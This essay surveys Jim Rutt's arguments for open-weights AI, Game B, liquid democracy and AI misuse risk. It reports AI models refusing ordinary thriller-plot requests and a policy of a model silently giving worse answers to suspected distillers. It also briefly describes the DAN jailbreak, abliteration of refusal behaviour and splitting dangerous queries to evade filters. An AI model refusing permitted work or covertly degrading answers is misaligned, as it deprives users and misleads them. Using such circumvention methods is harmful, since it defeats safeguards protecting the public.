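# Jim Rutt on Open-Source AI and Decentralization

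## Who Jim Rutt is and what he means by Game B

Jim Rutt (1953–2026) was an American technology executive, the host of an interview podcast and a founder of Game B, a loose movement to replace the present social order with a less competitive one. He preferred AI models that anyone can download and alter to models that a few companies or states control, though he accepted that some people would misuse open models. In Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), a podcast conversation with Spencer Greenberg, he said that the technology was too easy to reproduce for anyone to stop it, so "we're just going to have to deal with it."

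Rutt knew large technology companies from helping to run them. He was chief technology officer of the publishing group that became Thomson Reuters. In 1999 he became chief executive of Network Solutions, which registers internet domain names, and he negotiated its $15 billion sale to Verisign before leaving in 2001, according to Virginia Tech's *Jim Rutt*. He then went to the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, and later chaired it. Researchers there study complex systems, in which many simple parts interact to produce behaviour that is very hard to predict. Rutt said he had mainly learned modesty from the subject about forecasting how a society will develop, which helps explain why Game B has no blueprint.

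Rutt hosted The Jim Rutt Show from his home in the mountains of Virginia. The writer Jonathan Rowson, in *howdy on the other side*, remembered him as equally sceptical and curious on the show. Rutt died of brain cancer on 27 May 2026. He was still recording episodes and working on a book about Game B near the end, according to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*.

Rutt also wrote software that used language models. In 2023 he was building a tool for screenwriters, which he demonstrated live for Greenberg. He typed in a two-sentence idea for a film about a doomed affair, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 expanded it into a synopsis. The program then sent the synopsis back to the model and asked for sixteen scenes. He planned to let the writer edit each scene description and have the model draft the dialogue, with numerical personality scores for every character. Later that year, in The Jim Rutt Show's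 *Brian Chau on AI Pluralism*, he described a small group working on the tool, which by then could take a writer from an idea to a full script in two or three days. His complaints about what companies let their models do therefore came partly from being a customer.

### Closed, open-weights and fully open-source models

A closed model runs on its owner's computers. Users send requests and get answers, but never see the weights, the millions or billions of trained numbers that determine how the model responds. The owner can log requests, refuse them and cancel accounts. Greenberg told Rutt in 2023 that this lets a company at least notice people who are using its model for harm and try to shut them out.

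Rutt gave his own small example of the drawback in early 2025, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Brian Chau on the Trump Administration and AI*. He had given Anthropic's model Claude a stock thriller plot in which a lawyer kills his wife and her lover and then tricks the police. Claude declined to write about murder or about subverting the justice system. Rutt was paying $20 a month for the service. A subscriber can reword the request or use another service, but has no access to the model itself.

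The developer of an open-weights model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the developer seeing how they use it. They can also fine-tune it, training it further on new examples to change its behaviour, including what it refuses to do. Rutt and Chau discussed R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The American company Perplexity altered R1 so that it would answer questions about Tiananmen Square. DeepSeek did not release the training data, so outsiders could change R1 but could not check what text it had learned from.

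In 2023, Rutt used the term fully open-source for a model that comes with "the corpus, the weights, and even the software that creates the weights". The corpus is the training text, which a user can inspect, add to or cut before training a new version from scratch. The obstacle is the cost of computing, which Rutt put at many millions of dollars. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had just announced two small language models that he described as open in this full sense, and he said he would probably put some of his own money into such projects.

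For misuse, the most important distinction is between closed models and the other two. Once people have copies of the weights, the developer has no technical means of monitoring them or taking the model back, whether or not the training text was also released. Rutt used these terms loosely. In the 2025 conversation he spoke of "open source" closing the gap with the big proprietary models, and a few minutes later remarked that DeepSeek had not released its training data.

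### Game A and Game B

Rutt's preference for open models is part of a larger political project. He used "Game A" to mean the way the world runs now, with companies and countries competing for growth and short-term financial returns. He granted that it produces new goods and more efficient factories, but complained that it uses up the biosphere to do so and damages people's minds.

Rutt dated his doubts to about 1994, when he was still an executive. In Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, an undated podcast, he said that he had identified the problem by then but had no solution. Around 2008 he talked for three or four hours with Jordan Hall, a technology entrepreneur and fellow trustee of the Santa Fe Institute, and found that they largely agreed about the problem. In 2012 he sent Hall and a few others a 64-page paper. Eight or nine people then met in Staunton, Virginia, and decided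 to start a political party.

The Emancipation Party launched in late 2012 with 25 or 30 core members and a list of reforms that included a basic income, a new monetary system and an end to the drug wars. Years later Rutt still gave the ideas top marks, but he had come to think the plan naive. The founders had assumed that adding ten reforms to the existing state and economy would be enough. "Game B" began as a whiteboard label for a way to bring people into the party. It soon replaced the party, because the group decided that no law could change enough. They wanted, in Rutt's phrase, "a new civilization-level social operating system".

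That phrase is vague, and the fuller descriptions are not much more precise. The volunteers who wrote the Game B wiki described it as self-organizing, networked, decentralized, and stable for long periods. They contrasted it with a "rivalrous" Game A, whose side effects and imbalances of power threaten human survival. Rutt and Hall did not help write the wiki, but Rutt called its account realistic and thought its vagueness was good while people were still finding out what Game B should be. In an essay that Rowson summarizes, Rutt listed Game B as one of five directions society might take, along with neofeudalism, neofascism, religious fundamentalism and collapse.

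In practice, Rutt wanted people to found settlements, which he called Proto-Bs, of about 150 people and at most 1,500. The figure of 150 comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who found that forager groups seldom grew larger before splitting, and linked this to how many people one person can keep track of. Hall added a reason from game theory. Two people who meet only once do best by cheating each other, but if they expect to meet repeatedly and remember what happened, they do better by cooperating. Cheats do badly in a group of 150 because everybody remembers everybody, whereas in a city they can move on to strangers.

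Proto-Bs would differ on purpose, because Rutt assumed that the theory was partly wrong and that the errors could be found only through trials. One might share income equally and another not at all. They would also trade and let members move between them under agreed common rules, which he thought set them apart from ecovillages. Arrangements that worked would spread until they formed a sizable economy.

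### The multipolar trap and deep peace

Late in 2022, while preparing a presentation for a possible funder, Rutt looked for arguments that it would be impossible to leave Game A. He told Clearer Thinking that he had unfortunately found one.

He argued that the countries with the strongest economies and the most inventive industries have also been the strongest in war, probably since about 1870 and since 1914 at the latest. A country that stops growing therefore becomes weaker than its neighbours even if it keeps every tank it has. For example (the calculation is not Rutt's), two countries might start with equal economies and each spend 3 per cent of income on defence, but one stops growing while the other grows by 3 per cent a year. After fifty years the second would have an economy about 4.4 times as large, and the first would have to spend some 13 per cent of its income to match its rival's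 military budget.

This is a multipolar trap, in which each party has to keep competing because the others do, though all would gain if everyone stopped. Rutt's examples were India and Pakistan, China and the United States, and the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly but still spent a larger share of income on arms than the United States does now. Even in peacetime, as long as governments fear a war, they need an economy that could win it. A whole country therefore can't adopt Game B, which gives up ever-growing use of resources.

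Rutt called the way out "deep peace", meaning a condition in which war has become unthinkable and no government plans its economy around defence. Greenberg objected that such a peace must hold even when one side sees a gain in breaking it. Rutt agreed and compared the problem to an evolutionarily stable strategy, a biological term for a pattern of behaviour that, once common, persists even if a few individuals behave differently. He then named two factors that might make deep peace stable in this sense.

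The first support is radical transparency, an idea Rutt credited to people he had talked with. Governments would keep no secrets. Any citizen could walk into any building, read any document and tell the world what was there, so nobody could rearm in secret. The second is a "social immune system", a collective response to anyone who breaks the peace, which he modeled on small forager bands. When a man tried to make himself dictator, the others laughed at him, then ignored him, then exiled him, and killed him if he came back. Rutt wanted an agreed series of steps like these, up to and including killing.

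The forager comparison is the weak part. A band can deal with a bully because he is one man among many and has the same weapons as everyone else. But anyone strong enough to crush a state with nuclear missiles would need the sort of military power that deep peace is supposed to make unnecessary. Repeated dealings keep a village honest because a villager who loses a goat to a thief can refuse to trade with him next year. They help less between states, since a country that disarms too early may not get another chance. Transparency helps only once everybody has adopted it, because the first government to open its files gives its rivals an advantage. Rutt said that he had no answer to how to get to deep peace, and that he hoped cleverer people would take up the question.

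### Liquid democracy

Rutt had a much more detailed plan for spreading power within a country. His essay *Liquid Democracy*, apparently from 2026, revived a proposal he first published in 2018 and 2019. Under it, every citizen may vote directly on every bill. Since few have the time, each citizen may also lend their vote on a given subject to a person or organization, who may pass it on. The citizen can take it back at any moment. Rutt suggested about 25 subjects.

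Suppose a voter lends her vote on defence to a cousin who is an Air Force major, and her vote on the environment to the Sierra Club, a conservation group. She keeps her vote on civil liberties. Her cousin supports a bill to buy 120 fighter aircraft. The voter thinks the aircraft are a waste of money, so she takes back her defence vote, casts it against the bill, and then lends it to someone who watches military spending. The Sierra Club still has her vote on the environment.

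None of this requires a change to the American constitution, because a candidate for Congress or a city council can promise to vote as constituents instruct through the system. Rutt also wanted the Treasury to pay delegates $5 a month for each voter they represent, or 20 cents per subject if the voter splits the votes among several delegates. This would cost about $12.7 billion a year in total, and a delegate who held all the votes of 1,000 people would earn $60,000 a year.

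The record so far is poor, as Rutt acknowledged. Demoex, a Swedish party that bound its councillor to online votes, got six proposals through a suburban council in twelve years. The German Pirate Party, whose members used software for this kind of delegation, fell from 8.9 per cent of the Berlin vote in 2011 to 1.7 per cent in 2016. Rutt blamed infighting, amateur candidates and a transparency so complete that internal quarrels ended up in the newspapers. That last criticism is in tension with the hopes he had placed in radical transparency three years earlier, though opening a government's arms depots is different from publishing a party's quarrels.

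The largest trials have taken place among holders of crypto tokens, who vote on how to run shared online projects, usually with one vote per token. Votes there became concentrated among a few people. Andrew B. Hall (2025), in *Liquid Democracy*, reports the same concentration in real-world uses, along with low participation, though he also sees signs of promise. Rutt also worried that the people who run the voting platform could steer the result, since they word the questions, define the subjects and recommend delegates. With bad rules for them, he thought, the system would be easier to capture than the Congress it was meant to improve.

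### Dispersed power and the race

Open models, Proto-Bs and liquid democracy all spread power more widely, and Rutt expected language models in particular to strengthen what he called the periphery against the core, the established institutions. But Game B also needs rivals to stop racing, and giving power to more people does not make them stop and may well make stopping harder. An agreement not to build a dangerous weapon needs the signature of everyone who could build it, since a single refusal is enough to frighten the rest, and five signatures are easier to get than five thousand. Rutt expected companies and other competitors to continue their multipolar traps using AI.

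However, the social immune system only works if power is already spread widely, because a population that depends on one government for its information and tools cannot inspect or resist that government. Small experiments can also begin before anyone solves the problem of war. A Proto-B of 150 people in Virginia needs no army, since the United States has one. But that protection is part of Game A, and the trap returns as soon as a whole country wants to adopt Game B.

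The dispersed groups would still need a way to act together, and Rutt's experience with this was discouraging. The original Game B community had perhaps a hundred members, all of whom he considered good-hearted. It broke up within a couple of years, partly over whether to reform institutions or work on oneself first. He told Denizen that the members had never even discussed governance, because they assumed it would emerge.

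## Why Rutt favours open models

Rutt gave two main reasons for favouring open models, one political and one economic. In 2023 he expected language models to strengthen established institutions whatever anyone did, and he wanted people outside those institutions to have the same tools. By February 2025 he had added that models might become a cheap standard product, like the servers in a data centre, so that no company could charge much for access.

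### Core and periphery

Rutt presented the political argument as a reply to Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher, and Tristan Harris, a former Google designer and critic of the technology industry. Both hold that AI will speed up Game A, the present competitive order. Rutt explained their view on Clearer Thinking in 2023. Companies, they argue, will use AI to launch more products, advertise them better and run their factories and supply chains more efficiently, so they will damage the biosphere sooner, leaving Game B less time to get started. Rutt thought this was a real risk and saw no way to prevent it.

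However, he thought that Schmachtenberger and Harris underestimated how much the periphery, outside the established institutions, would also gain. Open models let people working on alternatives to Game A avoid the companies' content restrictions and surveillance. Rutt added, without giving evidence, that the companies "almost certainly collude with the government". He wasn't sure whether Game A or the alternatives would gain more, but he thought it quite possible that the alternatives would. Either way, he thought the periphery had to learn to use the technology quickly.

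Publishing was his clearest example. A small group with an unusual idea rarely has the money or the writers to produce articles as polished as those in the New York Times. Later in 2023 Rutt told Brian Chau, an opponent of strict AI regulation, that language models would help such a group write articles most readers couldn't distinguish from the newspaper's. He didn't expect most of them to be good. On The Jim Rutt Show he compared the new voices to garage bands, saying that most are terrible but that rock and roll would never have progressed without them. He thought readers would need AI filters to find the good ones.

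Rutt also appealed to history, saying that personal computers destroyed every computer company that existed before 1977 except IBM, and that the internet then did the same to the newspaper industry. This is exaggerated (Hewlett-Packard, for one, survived), but small newcomers did overturn a large industry. However, Apple and Microsoft, which both began with a handful of people, are now among the largest companies in the world. The history therefore supports the claim that outsiders can win, but gives little reason to think that power stays dispersed afterwards.

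Much of the argument also applies to closed models. In the conversation with Chau, Rutt spoke of language models in general, and his own screenwriting program ran mainly on closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An open model adds independence from the supplier. In 2023 Rutt's team connected the program to a version of GPT-4 that could take in longer texts. That version refused the three-sentence plot about adultery and murder that he used for testing, although Claude 2, a Google model and two other versions of GPT-4 had all accepted it. Rutt acknowledged that this was a single data point, but he paid for some work to connect the program to Falcon 180B, an open-weights model that he had heard was less restrictive.

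The reply to Schmachtenberger also leaves part of the objection unanswered. Suppose, hypothetically, that the core has resources worth 1,000 and the periphery has 1. If AI adds a tenth to the core's resources and multiplies the periphery's by ten, the core grows to 1,100 and the periphery to 10. The periphery is now much stronger relative to the core, but Game A is also 10 per cent larger and uses up the biosphere faster. Many people on the periphery will also use AI to play Game A. Rutt expected that a founder with one or two skilled helpers would soon be able to build a significant company, which would add competitors to the race he wanted to end.

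Rutt had been too hopeful before about what access to information could do. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2026, he and Rufus Pollock, the founder of the Open Knowledge Foundation, discussed his early belief that accessible information would lead to a renaissance of democracy, and the later realization that "open knowledge does not make open minds". A model that can draft an argument is more useful to a small group than a library, but people still have to read the argument and be willing to change their minds.

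### The police state and the seventh risk

Rutt feared surveillance by governments as well as what companies might learn from people's chats. He told Greenberg that China was using facial recognition to build a nearly ironclad police state, and he suspected the American government of doing similar things. He said London had two million surveillance cameras. He thought the authorities had probably not yet connected them to advanced AI but soon would, and that people in the West had to resist.

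Open language models protect against only some kinds of surveillance. Someone who runs a model at home keeps their questions and drafts off a company's servers, where an official might ask to see them. But running a model at home doesn't protect anyone from street cameras, and the police can download open models too.

Rutt was open to some central control of computing. In October 2025 he interviewed Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. Soares wanted a treaty against building superintelligence, and would require anyone with more than about eight H100s (Nvidia chips for AI work) in one place to show what they were using them for. Rutt objected that Americans would call this tyranny. He then suggested a "priesthood of the power supply" that would supervise the electricity going into any centre above the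 same threshold and could cut it off if its members saw something dangerous. This would give a few people a great deal of power. It would not affect someone using a small open model on a home computer, but anyone training a large one would depend on the priesthood to keep their electricity on.

In 2023 Greenberg raised a different danger, one that doesn't require bad intentions. He imagined a company worth $100 trillion that did most of the world's cognitive labour. Rutt was doubtful at first because he didn't see why there should be a single winner. Then he thought of hedge funds, which build their own trading technology. A firm might do the same for intellectual property, he said, if it were the first to work out how to use AI to make films, books and TikTok videos far better than people can. He added runaway first-mover advantage to his list of AI risks as the seventh item.

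### Why models might become a commodity

In the February 2025 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt and Chau discussed why such an advantage might not last. Chau thought people had relied too much on lessons from social media, where each new member of Facebook makes it harder to start a rival. Rutt connected this with Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value grows with the square of its membership because every member can interact with every other.

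Under Metcalfe's law, a network with ten times as many members as another is worth 100 times as much. Rutt thought an exponent of 1.5 was more realistic than 2, which would make the larger network worth about 32 times as much. The value per member is then ten times as high in the larger network under Metcalfe's law, and about three times as high under Rutt's version. A newcomer with a somewhat better product will therefore struggle to attract anyone.

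Language models have no built-in network effect. A model doesn't answer a tax question better because the user's neighbours have accounts with the same company, except to the extent that the company learns from their conversations. Rutt thought the history of the personal computer might be a better guide.

Rutt hoped that language models would develop the way computers had. He had owned an Apple II, a proprietary machine that other firms could not clone. IBM then brought out a computer with a design he described as essentially open. Other manufacturers sold near copies and later fully compatible machines, and competed to make them faster and cheaper. IBM eventually left the business because it could no longer make the profits it wanted, but descendants of its design now fill the world's data centres. Buyers care only about speed, price and reliability. Linux, a free operating system, then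 removed another chance for a supplier to charge heavily. Rutt said it would not necessarily be a bad thing if nobody remembered OpenAI in five years.

### Distillation and DeepSeek

Models could become interchangeable in this way through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. The weaker model can learn more from these answers than from the same amount of ordinary text, because a good answer shows it exactly what to do. The developer does not need the strong model's weights. An ordinary paid account may be enough, so a company that sells access to a closed model could be giving its customers what they need to imitate it.

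OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had done this with ChatGPT, though Chau said there was no conclusive evidence. Rutt pointed out that anyone could now use DeepSeek's own models as the source and so pass the ability on to other models. In Chau's view, this nearly reverses the Facebook effect, since each improved model makes it easier for the next developer to catch up.

DeepSeek had also reduced the cost of training. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, reportedly cost $5.6 million to train. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict several words ahead instead of only the next one, and used a form of attention (the part of the calculation that relates each word to the earlier ones) that needs fewer steps. Chau thought V3 was more important than the famous R1, which came out the following month and added long chains of reasoning to V3. Rutt tried R1 and found that it got facts wrong somewhat more often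 than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but reasoned at least about as well.

Rutt had previously been "kind of in the middle" on whether open or proprietary models would win. A little later in the conversation, one speaker says he has moved from neutral to "pretty strongly betting that open source will be the final winner", though not with complete certainty. In the show's rough transcript, this remark is attributed to Chau, but it is more likely to be Rutt's, because Chau had campaigned for open models for some time and only Rutt had described himself as undecided.

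Distillation has limits that matter for Rutt's seventh risk. His imagined film company would sell films, not access to its model, so competitors could not put a hundred thousand questions to the model. Even a company that does sell access can try to prevent distillation. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski describes a policy Anthropic adopted in 2026 that allowed its product to silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticized it.

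### Who profits from a cheap model

Rutt named AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google and Facebook as companies that had built large businesses on commodity computing. These are awkward examples for someone who wanted power to be dispersed. Cheap servers and free software prevented any one firm from controlling the underlying technology, but they also lowered costs for the few firms that came to dominate cloud computing, search and social networking. Facebook was the kind of company whose network effects he had just described. If models become a commodity, power may instead concentrate among the owners of the most popular products built on them.

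An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes this as the usual pattern, in which each wave of computing has begun with many inventors and ended with a winner who gradually closed the system. It argues that a market stays open when customers can easily replace one component with another, whatever their licences. Rutt's screenwriting program met this test because it used models from several companies for different jobs. A person whose files, contacts and work history are all in one AI service would find it harder to leave.

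Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, shows both sides of the argument. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative* that Cursor, which he values at $50 billion, built its flagship model on open weights from China. If the disputed passage is his, Rutt had advised people to assume that models would become radically cheaper and to concentrate on applications, and Cursor did well by doing so. But the money has gone to Cursor's own product.

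A company can also give a model away to weaken its competitors. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison (2026) quotes from the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A free model hurts small laboratories that hoped to sell one, even though it helps anyone who wants to build on it.

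Rutt could accept all this and still think commodity models are better than the alternative. Chau compared a world in which three people control AI to Saudi Arabia, where a few people own the resource everyone depends on. An application company that uses open weights at least has no supplier who can cut it off, which is a gain, but a smaller one than Rutt's political argument requires.

### Rutt's forecasts

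In the spring of 2023, Rutt predicted a fully open equal of GPT-4 within six months, and of GPT-5 within a year to 18 months. Both dates were too early. DeepSeek's V3, which Chau considered comparable to GPT-4, came out in December 2024, more than a year after the first deadline. It was also not fully open, because DeepSeek did not publish its training text. The second deadline passed before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. By then, Surtani (2025) was already arguing in *GPT-5 is getting all the buzz* that the new open models mattered more.

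Rutt's reasoning about costs explains his optimism. He thought the price of a given amount of computing would halve every year, so a model that cost $64 million to train would cost $2 million five years later. He also estimated that each new generation of GPT had taken about eight times the resources of the last but was only two or two and a half times as capable. At that rate, three more generations would need 512 times the resources and be about 8 to 16 times as capable. He expected these diminishing returns to slow the leaders while open projects caught up cheaply.

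But the leaders kept spending, and Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, far too much for the single "crypto bro" who Rutt thought could pay for one. That estimate is not directly comparable with DeepSeek's figure, which covers only training. Rutt had allowed for spending on this scale, telling Greenberg that open models would probably be about six months behind but that someone who spent $10 billion might get two years ahead.

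His estimate of the gap has proved more accurate than his dates. In early 2025 Chau put Meta's open Llama models six to nine months behind the best closed models, and DeepSeek's only a month or two behind. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, has tracked scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Closed models had an enormous lead in 2023. After R1 the two groups were level for nearly a year, until closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Fable 5 moved ahead in 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Willison (2026), in *The Open Weight Revolution with Simon Willison*, it showed that open-weights models could compete directly with the best closed ones. By late 2026 open models were again some months behind.

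A general score may understate the gap between open and closed models in specialized work. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* expects large gaps in fields such as law and health care, because developers increasingly train on material that isn't on the public web and that others can't easily copy. Rutt had sold information services to lawyers and scientists, and knew that some customers pay a high premium for the best. But he said most don't, and might never notice the difference between the newest closed model and an open one.

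That is a good answer for the economic argument, because a screenwriter can manage well with last year's model. It is weaker for the political argument, which concerns a contest between the periphery and the core. A campaign group whose opponents always have a better model is at a disadvantage even if its own improves every year.

### Dependence on Chinese laboratories

Most of the best open models now come from China. Dotan (2026) says in *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* that American laboratories have lost ground to Chinese ones since DeepSeek's success. Alderson lists MiniMax, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen among the leaders in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, and places Google's and OpenAI's open models generally behind them.

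American companies have responded with open-weights models. OpenAI released one in two sizes in August 2025, and Altman told Fortune (2025) that he wanted the world to build on open AI made in the United States. Meta released new ones in August 2026, when, according to Fortune's *Open Source*, Mark Zuckerberg complained that American restrictions were helping foreign laboratories.

Rutt hoped people would escape surveillance by running their own models, but the size of the newest ones makes this difficult. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each takes only half a byte, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires about 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Soares put the price of eight such chips at over $100,000, so 18 would cost at least $225,000. A university or a medium-sized company could afford that. Most individuals would have to use a smaller model or rent time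 on someone else's machines, where the owner might be able to see what they were doing.

Chinese laboratories may also find it harder to keep supplying open models. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had used such centres, many of them outside China, for access to Nvidia chips they could not import. A laboratory that loses this access will probably have less computing power to train its next model.

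Konwinski wants universities, governments, charities and companies to pay for a shared research centre with enough computing power to work on frontier models. He concedes that it could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but it would make the supply of open models less dependent on a few companies' commercial plans. IBM's competitors could go on making compatible computers after IBM lost interest because each machine was fairly cheap to design, whereas someone has to pay for a language model's next training run.

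## The misuse dangers Rutt weighs against openness

Greenberg objected to open models because nobody can spot the people who misuse them and cut them off, as the owner of a closed model sometimes can. When he asked Rutt on Clearer Thinking in 2023 whether this worried him, Rutt replied, "Not so much."

Developers of open models train them to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo this training. According to Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, this takes little skill or money, and thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions are already on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. To abliterate a model, a programmer finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. A developer who regrets a release can publish a safer version but can't delete the copies other people have. *AI Researchers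 and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the safety proposals of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fail for open models because they assume bad actors don't have the weights.

Rutt told Chau on The Jim Rutt Show in 2023 that he had been one of the first to popularize "Do Anything Now", a prompt that bypassed ChatGPT's restrictions. OpenAI, which owned the model, blocked the prompt after about two weeks. If the same prompt had worked on a downloaded model, it would have kept working on every existing copy.

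However, owners miss a lot of misuse. On The Jim Rutt Show in March 2024, in *Vance Crowe Interviews Jim Rutt on AI Risk*, Rutt explained that someone could divide a biological weapons project into questions that seem unrelated, then combine the answers by hand. They could also write a program that uses one AI to search for ways around another's restrictions. He gave the companies some credit for fighting this but didn't expect them to succeed every time.

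### Could anyone stop open models?

Rutt was not very worried in 2023 because he thought nobody could prevent open models. The basic code for a large language model was already public, and the main remaining obstacle was the cost of computing, which he expected to keep falling. When an open letter that March called for laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, Rutt compared it to "a mouse pissing on the blade of a bulldozer". He still took the extreme risks seriously, and that year he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

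Even if Rutt was right that powerful open models will appear whatever anyone does, releasing one may still be unacceptable because it makes the model available sooner. Suppose that a dangerous model costs $80 million to train and that the richest person who would publish it can spend $10 million. If the cost halves every year, as Rutt expected, that person can afford it in three years. A company that publishes its own version today gives the people working on vaccines and software repairs three fewer years to prepare.

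A similar disagreement came up when Rutt interviewed Soares in October 2025. Soares described how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues not to publish a result that pointed to nuclear weapons, because he didn't want Hitler to learn of it. Rutt objected that this hadn't worked too well globally, since the Americans had the bomb within a few years. But Szilard was trying to keep the bomb from Germany, which never built one. Secrecy can be useful even if it only affects who gets a technology first.

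Rutt's prediction also made release sound less optional than it is. The best open models of 2026 came from a small number of laboratories, most of them Chinese, and each decided for itself whether to publish its models. However, American law can't make a Chinese laboratory keep its weights private, and an American laboratory that holds back may lose users to a Chinese one. This multipolar trap makes Rutt's pessimism about a general halt easier to understand.

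Rutt gave a better argument for openness itself when he talked to Crowe. His heart leaned towards open source because he didn't trust small, closed groups to manage the step from human-level AI to something far more intelligent. He mentioned the Chinese army and the American National Security Agency, and said he trusted the agency only a little more than the army. But he said the choice between open and closed development was unsettled.

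Some proposals fall between releasing everything and releasing nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes selective openness, partly so that careless releases now don't rule out safe ones later. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* would permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce at lower cost. It also recommends that regulators consider how confident they are in their estimates of harm, since many arguments for restriction rest on speculation. Both approaches require somebody to judge what a particular model can do before its release, a step that Rutt's "just deal with it" leaves out.

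### The six risks

Rutt gave Greenberg a list of six AI risks and added the first-mover risk later in the conversation. He took the third from Schmachtenberger, and the fourth and fifth from Forrest Landry, a frequent guest on his show. He didn't sort them by how open models would affect them, so the right-hand column is an inference from his descriptions.

| Risk | Likely effect of open models |
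|---|---|
| An AI designs smarter and smarter successors until one kills everyone ("Yudkowsky risk", after the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky) | Probably worse, because more groups can build on strong models, though more outsiders can also study them |
| People use existing AI to do harm on purpose | Worse, because no owner can refuse or close an account |
| AI speeds up Game A | Unclear, because open models help both Game A and its opponents |
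| People hand over decisions to AI and lose the ability to make them | Little change |
| Over a century or more, data centres, power plants and chip factories take over the living world's space | Little change |
| Software puts more layers between people and real life | Little change |

Rutt was least worried about the fifth risk. He thought the sixth would be severe and would come fairly soon. By the time he spoke to Crowe, he listed nine risks, including lost jobs and governments too incompetent to deal with the rest. He now thought the most likely cause of a disaster was "epistemological decay", in which people take in so much false information that they can no longer make sensible decisions together under a system of government designed in 1787.

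### The fake party and the information agent

Rutt told Chau in 2023 that he had experimented with producing political propaganda himself. He invented a new Communist Party USA that would slavishly follow the Chinese one, and had GPT-4 write its speeches and position papers. He thought they were better than the work of an average political staffer, and estimated that one person with $5,000 a month could run such a party. He also said someone could produce a newspaper full of made-up stories that looked and read enough like the New York Times to fool an average American.

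GPT-4 is a closed model, so producing propaganda doesn't require open weights. A speech for an invented party looks much like a speech for a real one, and OpenAI could have read all of Rutt's requests without knowing what he meant to do with the results. Greenberg's objection is therefore weaker for propaganda than for a request to build a weapon. Chau also pointed out that anyone could already send a false claim to millions of people, and that a language model only improved the style. Rutt partly agreed. He wanted small groups to have this ability, but people with worse aims could use it to produce the fake newspaper.

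His remedy was the information agent, personal software that would read a user's news and social media first. It would throw out the rubbish, summarize the rest and link to the originals. In a more ambitious version, the agents of people who knew each other would share what they found. Rutt also wanted the agent to include some things its owner hadn't asked for.

He based the idea on email. Because sending a message cost a fraction of a cent, spam was increasing so fast in 1995 and 1996 that email seemed likely to become unusable. Filters that analysed the words in each message then improved enough to keep email usable, and they also made spam less profitable. In Rutt's example, a spammer could make a profit if one message in 100,000 succeeded. If a filter stops 99 per cent of them, only 1,000 reach anyone, and one of those has to succeed.

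Rutt expected agents to remove advertisements as well, so websites would have to charge. He estimated that Twitter earned about a dollar a month per active user, which he thought a subscription could easily replace. He first predicted that leading users would demand these agents within 90 days, then revised this to examples within six months and general use in about two years. Nearly a year later, he was still telling young entrepreneurs that there was a trillion dollars to be made by building them.

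An open model would suit this job because an agent supplied by a social network might not delete that network's advertisements. But Rutt acknowledged that an agent also puts another layer between its owner and other people, so his remedy for the flood of rubbish adds to the sixth risk on his list.

Filtering works on propaganda because propaganda has to reach someone's attention, and because a few failures don't matter much. A spam filter that misses one message in a hundred is still good, but if one engineered virus in a hundred gets past a country's defences, it can infect people who have never been online. Nor can the software that sorts a patient's news protect her when an attack takes down her hospital's computers.

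### Home-made plagues

On The Jim Rutt Show in February 2025, Rutt asked Chau whether regulation might be justified if people could use AI to edit genes at home and create "super virulent plagues", or to build bombs that destroy electronics. Chau replied that much of the alarm came from confusing language models with military AI. He told a story in which Mark Zuckerberg, asked at a congressional hearing whether Meta's open model could give out the recipe for a toxin, took out his phone and found the recipe on Google. If this information is so dangerous, Chau asked, why hasn't it caused a disaster already? He thought the fear came from a habit, formed after the September 2001 attacks, of suspecting neighbours of terrorism.

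Rutt thanked him and ended the programme without saying whether he agreed, but his other statements suggest that he didn't, at least not entirely. He had told Crowe that splicing Ebola into the common cold was among the scarier things people might do with existing AI. In October 2025 he told Soares that misuse of this kind could end human life before anyone built a superintelligence. This was one of his reasons for opposing Soares's treaty, which he feared would draw attention away from misuse. Soares answered that politicians who realize how powerful AI can be usually start to notice both problems.

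Chau was right that a search engine can find a great deal of dangerous biology, but a beginner can't learn from a recipe why the cells in the dish have died. Götting and colleagues (2025) tested practical laboratory problems like this in *Virology Capabilities Test*. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22 per cent of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model got about 44 per cent right on the test. On these questions, at least, the model could provide answers that experts with a search engine didn't find.

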